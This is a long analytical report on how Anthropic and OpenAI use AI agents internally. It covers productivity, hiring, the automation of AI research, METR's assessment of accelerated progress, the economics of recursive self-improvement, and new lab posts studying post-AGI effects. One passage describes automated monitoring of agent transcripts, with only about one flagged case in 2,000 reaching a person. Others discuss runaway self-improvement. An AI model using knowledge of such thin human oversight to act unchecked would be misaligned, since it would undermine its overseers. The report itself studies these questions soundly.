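Commits are a poor measure of value. A commit may fix a spelling mistake or redesign a database, and an agent can split a single change into several commits or write code that nobody needs. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledged that more code was not necessarily better or more useful to the business. They found no significant difference between AI-written and human-written code in how much engineers later deleted, removed because of bugs or reversed. That is reassuring, although some problems take longer than a few months to appear,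 and engineers may not recheck code that seems to work.

To find out whether the tools caused the increase, the researchers followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who did not. The adopters' output rose sharply after they adopted the agents. Comparing each engineer's output before and after adoption removes permanent differences between people, such as skill, but not differences in timing. For instance, an engineer might adopt an agent because they have just started a large project, and would have written more code that month anyway. The researchers acknowledged that adopters might have been more productive already or working on bigger projects.

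Measures from other departments are closer to useful results, and most of them rose less. Between December and May, deals per salesperson rose to 1.7 times their earlier level, hires per recruiter and invoices per accounts clerk to 1.4 times, and contracts per legal employee to 3.1 times. But rapid growth can also produce these increases. When many more businesses want to buy Claude, a salesperson can close more deals without working any better, and the legal department has more contracts to process.

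The same caution applies to revenue. Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, reports that Anthropic earns two to four times as much per employee as Google and Meta did when they were growing at a comparable rate. Its agents may be one reason. Another is that much of the work of serving customers takes place in data centres, as it would at any company that sells the use of an AI model. Labs also depend more on rented chips than Google and Meta did when they were young.

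### Human attention becomes the limit

Wilmers and colleagues called human attention the bottleneck for what agents can produce, because agents spend about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person to give instructions, check a result or make a decision. In an hour-long session, the agent works for 12 minutes and waits for 48. Making the model twice as fast would shorten the session to 54 minutes, while employees replying twice as fast would shorten it to 36.

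Waiting is not necessarily wasteful, because an idle agent costs little compared with an idle employee, and a session can stay open while someone has lunch. Hochstein, a software engineer, noted that the study did not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. But if agents wait a long time, an engineer who wants more work from them needs either more time to direct them or a way for them to continue safely without direction.

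Employees also can't read everything the agents write. The researchers estimated the reading time from the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, in an average week of sessions. They assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours needed to read a week of agent output | As a share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |
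| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Sales | 35 | 88% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |

The figure for engineers and researchers works out at about 6.4 million words per person every week. They couldn't read that much even without sleeping, and they wouldn't want to, because they can run tests on most code instead of reading every line. But they have to trust whatever they neither read nor test. That trust becomes more important as the amount of AI-written code grows, and by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase.

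Even deciding which agent to deal with first takes attention. An engineer compared the agents to children who sound equally concerned about a cut finger and an unopened juice box. Hochstein connected this to a problem that researchers in human-machine teamwork described more than 20 years ago. To cooperate well, an agent needs some idea of what the person is trying to do and when to interrupt. The engineer's agents lacked this, so the engineer had to sort their requests.

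### Meta-work and meetings

Wilmers and colleagues call the work of building, directing and monitoring agents "meta-work". An engineer doing meta-work might write the specification for a task that several agents will share, tell one agent to check another's output, or review how well each agent performed. Some employees have built agents that sort other agents' requests and pass on only those that need a person. Zhou reported that the number of guides employees write to tell agents how to do particular jobs grew from a few hundred to 8,500.

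Meta-work made up 22% of employees' interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. Infrastructure staff had the highest share, at 29%. These figures don't measure shares of total working time, because people also work outside these sessions. At the 22% rate, someone who spent half the week in sessions would spend about 11% of the week on meta-work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents, but the session data don't show this.

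The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Part of the increase came from the company's growth and its hiring of non-technical staff, who tend to have more meetings. But meeting time also rose 16% among technical employees who don't manage anyone. The researchers think people whose agents handle the routine programming spend more of their time deciding what to build, which they have to discuss with colleagues. Growth may also explain some of the 16%, because a company that triples in size needs more coordination.

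Agents have also changed how people share information. Employees told the researchers that Anthropic discourages working in private messages and holding meetings without notes, presumably because agents can use only what somebody has recorded. Keeping records lets colleagues follow decisions too, but it may make people less willing to raise a doubt before they are sure of it. The published findings do not show whether that has happened.

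### Whom Anthropic hires and moves

The researchers analysed thousands of assessments that hiring managers wrote about applicants. For technical jobs, managers had come to emphasise judgement and independent work more, and knowledge of a particular field relatively less. For other jobs, they looked more for attention to customers and commitment to Anthropic's mission, and less for skill at carrying out tasks. Managers mentioned an applicant's use of AI tools in about 5% of technical assessments and 7% of non-technical ones in 2024, and in roughly 15% and 28% by 2026.

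These criteria favour experienced applicants, since it is hard to demonstrate good judgement without having made important decisions. Hochstein doubted that Anthropic tests for judgement directly and suspected that interviewers infer it from the usual coding and system design exercises. If he is right, the assessments may be a better guide to what managers say they want than to what they can measure.

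Anthropic has also moved staff to other work as their tasks disappeared. One team wrote short texts for its website, such as the greetings users see when they open Claude, until it handed that writing to AI in spring 2026. The team then moved on to writing instructions for Claude and tests of its answers. Employees who had been at the company for at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. Anthropic is also building a system that tracks demand for particular jobs, so it can move people before their work runs out. Moving staff is fairly easy for a company that is tripling in size, as Anthropic is, because it has other jobs to offer, but most companies that automate work are not growing that fast.

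In January 2026, shortly before most of these changes, Anthropic expanded Labs, a group that builds experimental products around what its newest models can do. Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, stepped down as chief product officer to build products there with Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, and Ami Vora took over the main product organisation. Anthropic said it needed to organise its work differently because AI was progressing so quickly. Labs' record partly justified the expansion, since Claude Code began as one of its experiments. But large software companies often keep a small group for new ideas apart from the staff who maintain existing products, so the expansion is weak evidence of when Anthropic expects powerful AI.

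### An earlier survey

The changes of 2026 seem larger when compared with the situation a year earlier. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work.

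At that time Claude Code typically took about 20 actions before it needed human input, twice as many as six months earlier. Employees in the survey mostly gave it tasks that were easy to check, and kept design and strategy for themselves. They treated it more as a collaborator than as something they could leave to work alone. One security engineer described a solution from Claude as clever in a dangerous way, like the work of a very talented junior. Some employees thought Claude was making junior engineers bolder and more productive.

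Within a year, managers were hiring a smaller share of junior engineers. In the earlier interviews, an employee had said that junior colleagues came with questions less often because they could ask Claude. People who mentor juniors less may also find it easier to work without them.

The survey's productivity figures are weaker evidence than the later study's records because employees estimated their own gains. Anthropic acknowledged that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI helped them. The company also recruited some participants by contacting them directly, and enthusiastic users may have been more likely to take part. Anthropic's records gave the estimates some support, as engineers merged 67% more pull requests (proposed code changes) per day after adopting Claude Code. That figure is not comparable with the fivefold rise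 in commits in 2026, because one pull request can contain many commits.

### Anthropic's interest in the results

Anthropic published the study ten days before it filed publicly for its listing. A finding that Claude raises output and lets a company hire fewer beginners is good advertising to potential business customers and investors. In the Guardian, outside researchers questioned the study's framing and the motives behind it, according to Bot Mutiny. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that nobody outside Anthropic has verified the figures, and discloses that Anthropic's AI helped build Token Runner's site.

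Deliberate exaggeration is less likely because two of the study's authors work elsewhere and have academic or professional reputations to protect. The study also includes unflattering details, such as the "eternal pressure" one employee felt to work as fast as possible, and the admission that protecting current staff does nothing for people the company never hires. In July, McCrory had also published a much less dramatic conclusion, which Anthropic would have had little reason to publish if it wanted every study to make Claude look revolutionary. He wrote that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", according to Fortune (2026). Workers in jobs that Claude can largely automate had not fared worse than others.

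The two findings are compatible because Anthropic is an extreme case. Its employees get the newest models first, much of their work is programming, which AI does especially well, and the company can help them redesign their jobs around its own product. The authors warned that many of its practices would not work across the economy. Meta had restructured based on a forecast of what agents would soon do, whereas Anthropic's managers mostly changed their hiring after seeing what Claude could already do.

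For that reason, the fall in junior hiring is better evidence of what AI can do now than of when Anthropic expects powerful AI. Hiring still always involves some guess about the future, because a junior engineer may take years to become an expert. Hochstein worried that if the industry stops training juniors, it will eventually run out of senior engineers. A company that expected AI to take over senior work within a few years would worry less about that.

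In a companion survey of 1,334 Anthropic employees, more than half thought that AI would be able to do at least 80% of their work by 2030. Zhou reported that only 5% of 10,980 American adults thought the same about their own jobs. Managers who expect AI to be able to do most of the work have little reason to spend years training new engineers, but the same is true of managers who can hire trained engineers from other companies.

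## OpenAI and Anthropic: plans to automate AI research

OpenAI plans to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and announced in September 2026 that it already had an "automated research intern". The same month, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Both companies sell the agents they described, so outside checks are especially valuable. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the change to AI. But Anthropic withheld most of the evidence behind that conclusion. Economists who modelled the process also doubt that it can keep accelerating by itself yet.

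### What changes when agents run the experiments

To improve a model, researchers choose an idea, write the code for it and run an experiment to compare it with the old version. If the idea works, they build it into the company's next large model. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, divides this work into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. A lab that expects agents to take over building and running experiments needs fewer people for those phases. Most of its researchers would choose questions and check answers instead.

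Automating research appeals to labs because it could give them far more researchers. Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought Research told Transformer, in *When AI starts writing itself*, that only "double digits" of top researchers may be behind today's biggest innovations. A company with an AI as good as those people could run thousands or millions of copies of it. Dean Ball predicted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that each leading lab's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI agents.

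Such a lab would also spend its money differently, because agents need chips to run on and more chips for the experiments they start. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Over 250 working days that comes to more than $150,000, as much as many engineers earn. About one researcher in ten used more than $7,000 a day. The median had been close to zero in February and rose most steeply from late July. Willison (2026) guessed that staff gained access at that point to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

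When AI agents speed up part of a research project, the remaining work increasingly limits how fast the project can go. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project takes ten weeks, nine for coding and experiments and one for people to choose the question and check the answer. If agents do the nine weeks' work ten times faster, the whole project takes 1.9 weeks. That is only about five times faster, and people's share of the time has risen from a tenth to more than half. Even infinitely fast agents could not bring the project below one week. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that it ran into this limit when Claude wrote code faster than people could review it.

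Anthropic responded by automating some of the checking too. Claude now reviews proposed changes to the company's code before they go in, and Anthropic estimated that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The company also automates checks on its agents' conduct. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Automated systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, so they increasingly check only a small sample that AI has selected.

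### OpenAI's intern and researcher

In October 2025, Altman set OpenAI the goals of building an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that by March 2026 the company had made a fully automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years and was combining its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Pachocki, the chief scientist, imagined "a whole research lab in a data center". This goal has had to compete with other priorities, including Brockman's push for revenue.

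On 6 September OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It used "research intern" to mean a system that people can direct to do "well-defined research tasks", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Heaven had reported much the same description in March, so OpenAI does not seem to have lowered its standard at the last moment.

Some of OpenAI's evidence shows only that researchers use agents a great deal. Agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, and each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI acknowledged that its compute had also grown, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. eWeek similarly pointed out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

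A more persuasive sign is that researchers ask each other for help less often. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions so it could work on other improvements. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where the questions had moved.

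OpenAI also measured how often agents succeeded. An AI classifier judged the outcome of researchers' tasks and estimated how long each would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, since the definition allows for human direction and human interns need help too. However, four to eight hours is at most one working day, much less than the "few days" in the definition, and OpenAI found that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. The intern seems to be a very useful assistant for tasks that someone else chooses and supervises.

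OpenAI describes the AI researcher due in March 2028 as a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. The description gives no task length or success rate, so the company will have a lot of freedom to decide whether it has met the deadline.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki published his own essay that weekend about the growing dangers, hoping that the industry would slow down and calling for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI admitted in its post that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Pachocki's essay is better evidence that OpenAI's senior researchers expect automation to succeed than the intern announcement is. Few people ask for binding rules on something they think is decades away, although warnings can also make a product sound impressive.

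### Anthropic's code, experiments and index

By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative, because it can't trace all of Claude's code and the remainder includes files that other software generated. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic wrote that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

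Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic also tested how well Claude runs experiments. In one test, Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need 4 to 8 hours to make it 4 times faster.

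METR got much weaker results from a similar test with a harder starting point. It gave six AI models a training program that enthusiasts had already made very fast and let each spend up to $10,000, but the agents managed only small improvements, The Decoder reported. The enthusiasts had needed roughly 16 hours for each further 1% of speed, mostly spent on ideas that failed. Frontier labs have also been optimising their methods for years, so METR's test may be the better guide to how much agents can add to the labs' work. Anthropic warned that its 52-fold speed-up depended on how much room for improvement the original program had left.

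In another experiment, Anthropic gave the agents more freedom. It had them investigate whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, the question that OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied in 2023. The researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people working for about a week found methods that closed 23% of the gap. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

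People keep their clearest advantage in choosing problems well, which researchers call taste. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had sent a session in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude may already be useful for catching mistakes, but on this evidence a lab would lose a great deal by letting it choose the direction of research.

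In September Anthropic combined information about its work into an R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3 Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. For example, an engineer might ask Claude to find out why a model's test scores have dropped, and then check its explanation.

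Anthropic's own models rated the work, using Slack messages and other internal records. By August, 26% of it was at AL4 and more than 90% was at AL3 or above, but none had reached AL5. Anthropic acknowledged that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The rise from under 1% is more believable than the exact level, because a model might give Claude too much credit every month, which would inflate the 26% but could hardly explain the rise.

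Even an accurate index would not measure how much Claude contributes to progress. If Claude led the 26 most routine of a lab's 100 tasks, people might still make every decision that improved the next model.

### How much faster the research has become

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report that placed its July models below its early warning threshold for automated research.

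In May, METR (2026) had already questioned a staff survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report, finding that it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, finding it plausible that the models had crossed it.

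For its own assessment, published the same day, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 staff. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the passages quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

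| Measure at Anthropic | Increase | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' own estimate of their productivity with the best internal model | about 12 times | The same work without AI |
| Code merged per engineer, spring 2026 | 8 times | 2024 |
| Researchers' own estimate of their output, March 2026 | about 4 times | The same work without AI |
| Speed at which benchmark scores rise | 1.9 times | Before October 2025 |

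The 12-fold estimate comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. It is probably too high, but it and the smaller figure for benchmarks could both be right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 45% unchanged, the work overall would go about twice as fast.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, mainly through assisting researchers, but thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they are unlikely to have found one simply because they were looking for it. Three of the models they examined were unreleased and had finished training between July and October. Without such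 models, the estimate would have been closer to 1.7. People who can test only released models will therefore tend to notice an acceleration late.

The main weakness is that outsiders can't check the work. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

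Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic conceded only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in its registration papers for the listing. The two could disagree even if they accepted the same data, because METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic chooses a faster period as its baseline, the same progress might not count as a doubling. But the policy also covers a doubling that the company only expects, which makes it harder to argue that the threshold is still some way off.

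### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Research can speed up without entering a loop in which each improvement brings the next one sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when such a loop would begin. The paper calls the result "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI alone is enough to keep speeding up progress, even if the lab adds no more people or training compute. Tom Cunningham works at METR, and most of his co-authors are university economists.

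Their basic model follows a lab's algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when the lab needs less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Three numbers determine what happens:

- *a* is the percentage by which new improvements arrive faster or slower as a direct result of a 1% gain in efficiency. In most industries it is well below 1, because the easy ideas run out.
- *b* is the percentage by which new improvements arrive faster when the AI systems helping with the research become 1% more capable.
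- *c* is the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%.

The acceleration sustains itself if *a* + (*b* × *c*) is greater than 1. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 0.4, *b* is 1.5 and *c* is 0.3. The total is 0.85, so the percentage growth in efficiency gradually slows unless the lab adds people or chips. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and *b* rises to 2.5, the total is 1.15 and growth keeps getting faster. The acceleration may still end, because *b* can fall again if the lab runs short of chips for experiments or of people to make decisions that agents can't.

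Using the data available, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the loop of AI speeding up AI research would sustain itself only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made that research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated that each point had raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared. Ten points would make research about 2.4 times as productive at 9% a point, and about 4 times as productive at 15%. They concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but seemed to be getting stronger.

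This finding is compatible with METR's. Anthropic's progress could double in speed while the company also hired people and added chips, whereas the economists asked what would happen without either. Their 9% figure also relied on engineers' reported productivity gains, the kind of evidence METR had criticised. In a note for METR (2026) about an earlier version, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

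The economists also wanted labs to publish more data on how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of computing power, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. METR saw Anthropic's historical data on algorithmic efficiency, but the public version of its assessment leaves out much of the evidence on what is driving the speed-up. Anthropic could therefore probably make a better estimate than the economists did.

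METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated from Anthropic's index instead. He expected Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and thought nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year, which would make OpenAI's target of March 2028 conservative. But Claude's rapid rise at AL4 does not show how long it will take to reach AL5, where it would have to decide for itself which problems are worth solving.

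## New posts for studying the effects of AGI

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all looked for people to study how very capable AI would change economies, laws and governments. Anthropic put about 30 researchers into an institute under one of its founders. OpenAI appointed a "chief futurist", who left within six months, and Google DeepMind advertised for scientists to study the world after AGI. A lab that expected AGI soon would have good reason to create such posts, but they cost so little that a lab with serious doubts might create them too. Few company decisions seem to have followed from this research, and the clearest examples came from staff who work directly with the models.

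### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic founded the institute in March 2026 by combining three of its research teams. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what models can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, and Economic Research tracks AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy. The teams had around 30 people in total, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Most of the institute's first staff therefore already worked for Anthropic.

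Jack Clark, a co-founder who had run Anthropic's policy work, leads the institute as Head of Public Benefit. Sarah Heck took over the policy team, which argues for the company's positions on issues such as export controls and energy prices. The split separates the institute's researchers from the people who lobby governments, at least formally.

In its launch statement, Anthropic predicted "far more dramatic progress" within two years and wrote that extremely powerful AI was coming far sooner than many people think. Few companies have tied a reorganisation so directly to a forecast. The Decoder pointed out that the launch also came during a dispute with the US government, in which Anthropic had sued 17 federal agencies. An institute for the public good was useful publicity then, although Anthropic had been paying for this kind of research well before the dispute.

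The institute also appointed three people from outside. Matt Botvinick, a former senior director of research at Google DeepMind and a fellow at Yale Law School, leads work on AI and the rule of law. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, studies how AI could change the nature of economic activity. Zoë Hitzig, who had researched AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, connects the economists' work to model training. Her post is the most unusual of the three, because economists at a lab normally study a model after others have decided how to build it.

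### What the institute studies and publishes

*Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (Anthropic, 2026), published in May, sets out a research agenda on the economy, security threats, the behaviour of AI systems in everyday use, and AI's role in developing AI. Some of the questions, such as which firms adopt AI and why, would be useful whatever happens to AI progress. Others assume very fast progress. For example, the institute asks how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve each other faster than people can follow, and whether company leaders, boards and governments would make good decisions during one.

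The institute asks in its agenda whether AI companies, working with governments, could have "dials" to control how quickly AI spreads through each sector, much as a central bank can slow the economy by raising interest rates. If AI were replacing accountants faster than they could find other work, for example, companies might limit some uses of it for a time. The institute also asks whether using such dials would clearly benefit the public. They would give a few companies and officials a lot of power over other people's businesses.

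In March the Societal Impacts team published interviews with nearly 81,000 Claude users about their hopes and fears about AI, too soon after the institute's launch for the institute to have started the project. Anthropic's economists have since written about possible economic futures, robots' ability to do human jobs, and agents that trade on people's behalf, according to Anthropic's *Economics*. One of those economists, Maxim Massenkoff, also worked with David Roodman, an independent researcher, to review the evidence on retraining workers.

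The agenda promised more detail on how much AI was speeding up work inside Anthropic. The company published more in June and September, but later kept most of METR's best evidence on the subject private. Researchers inside a lab can see things that outsiders can't, but the lab decides how much to make public.

### Google DeepMind's advertisements

Google DeepMind started recruiting for this work earlier, advertising in 2025 for a scientist to study the influence of AGI on "economics, law, health/wellbeing, AGI to ASI [artificial superintelligence], machine consciousness, and education", as quoted in 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist*. One person could hardly be an expert in all of these subjects, so the lab may not yet have known what it most wanted to learn.

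By March 2026, Google DeepMind was recruiting for more technical work. Its *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research* (2026) describes a team "uniquely mandated to map the post-AGI future". The researcher would forecast AI progress and look for what might speed it up, slow it down or stop it. The work includes measuring how performance improves when a model uses more computing power to answer a question, or when many agents work together.

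The new scientist would also develop tests for AI that is better than people. Most tests compare a model's answer with an expert's. This stops working once no expert can solve the problem, so researchers need tasks whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. Those tests would help Google build such systems as well as prepare for them, so this advertisement seems less like an attempt to look responsible than the first one.

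DeepMind advertised a separate post, *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research*, for someone to study the "political, economic, social and cultural effects of AGI".

404 Media objected that no frontier lab had presented evidence that it was on the brink of AGI. That was a fair description of 2025, but a company can have reason to pay for such research before then. If its leaders thought there was even a 5% chance of AGI within a few years, a handful of salaries would be a cheap precaution. The lab had also employed people from outside computer science long before these advertisements. The philosopher Iason Gabriel was working there on the ethics of AI years before ChatGPT.

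The DeepMind Institute, which Hassabis helps direct in his new role, has since given this kind of work a more prominent place to appear.

### OpenAI's chief futurist

OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist, with one colleague working alongside him. In OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, he described the job as "seeing around corners to figure out what can go wrong" and finding benefits that people could bring about sooner.

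At an event that month, Achiam called the role "novel and experimental" (OpenAI, 2026). He said he would read widely, talk to experts and policymakers, and try to publish an essay every two weeks on AI's effects on society, the economy, science or security. He began as a technical safety researcher but came to think that no algorithm can settle what counts as an acceptable risk. He argued that people who will live with the technology have to agree on that first, and that engineers can then turn the agreement into specifications for a model.

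Achiam also worried about the speed of change. The Industrial Revolution took centuries and the internet took decades. AI went from producing near-gibberish to solving hard research problems in ten years. When an industry changes slowly, workers can retire or retrain while new firms replace old ones. If the change takes only a few years, many people may lose their income before new jobs appear, so he favoured larger or new social safety nets.

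In April OpenAI put its chief futurist on stage with Altman on the day it released a policy blueprint about superintelligence. In early July he announced that he was leaving, and his last day was the 24th. He gave no particular reason, but said he had long been thinking about leaving and could also pursue safe AGI from outside a lab. 莊 reported in *OpenAI再失一名元老！首席未來學家月底離職、服務逾9年、敢跟馬斯克拍桌* that OpenAI had not named a successor.

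The Chinese business news site Yicai dismissed the job as nominal, saying it had taken Achiam away from product safety and left him with no right to review new products before launch. He may never have had that right, though, and his small Mission Alignment team probably couldn't have stopped a launch either. Achiam said that as futurist he still joined internal discussions of products to "give my two cents", so he had some influence, but only if other people listened.

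### The Strategic Futures team

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, joined OpenAI on 6 July, the same week Achiam announced his departure. Ball leads a new team called Strategic Futures. OpenAI does not seem to have presented him as Achiam's replacement, but the two jobs overlap.

Ball's job comes with more formal influence. In Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, he wrote that his team would report to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and work on both OpenAI's internal rules and its proposals for legislation. He took the job because he expected labs to shape, and perhaps make, some of the most important decisions about governing AI. If he is right, an adviser inside a lab could have more influence than an official outside it. The groups he planned to work with included Preparedness, which lost its full-time head within weeks of his arrival.

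The team's main question is how a free society can preserve people's rights once AI changes what governments need from them. Governments have always depended on soldiers, police and civil servants to carry out orders, and on workers to pay taxes. Because these people can refuse to cooperate, they have some bargaining power, even under a bad ruler. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) argued that machines could take over the fighting and much of the administration, while data centres could replace workers as a source of revenue. Citizens might then keep the right to vote but lose much of the power that has made governments respect it.

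His answer is to balance power between many institutions, much as the US Constitution does. He argued that giving everyone unlimited access to AI would not work, because a single malicious person could then harm thousands. He proposed that high-stakes actions by AI systems that could hurt bystanders should be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, but that people should still be able to use AI anonymously in many other settings.

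This research makes little sense unless AI becomes far more capable. It is also uncomfortable for OpenAI, because Ball wrote that no single company or oligopoly should control the economy. But what he wrote is only his own view and does not commit the company to anything.

### Economists and AI welfare researchers

OpenAI appointed Ronnie Chatterji, a business professor at Duke University, as its chief economist in October 2024. His team's best-known study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), examined about 1.5 million conversations and found that more than 70% of use was unrelated to paid work. A company could want that information without expecting AGI. Google, for instance, has employed economists since the 2000s, partly to design its advertising auctions. Korinek's subject at Anthropic depends much more on very capable AI arriving.

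Wired reported in December 2025 that at least two of OpenAI's economic researchers had left because they thought the company had become reluctant to publish unwelcome findings. One was Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR. In a parting message he described a tension between doing rigorous research and serving as OpenAI's advocate. Kwon, who is now Ball's manager, told staff afterwards that OpenAI should also build solutions to the problems it raised, because it was putting the technology into the world. OpenAI denied the researchers' charge, but the episode is a reason for caution about any lab's research on its own effects.

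Anthropic has gone furthest in a more unusual field, the welfare of AI systems. In 2024 it hired Kyle Fish to investigate whether its models might have experiences or interests that matter morally, and what the company should do if they might. Anthropic says it is deeply uncertain whether they do. In August 2025 it let two Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. That November it promised to keep the weights of every model it had released for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases.

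A lab's research on model welfare is a poor guide to when it expects AGI, because suffering does not require great intelligence. Most people think that a mouse can suffer, for example. Someone could worry about the welfare of today's models while expecting AGI to take another 50 years. Model welfare does become harder to ignore as models grow more capable, since they behave more like people and run in far greater numbers.

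### How much the posts can change

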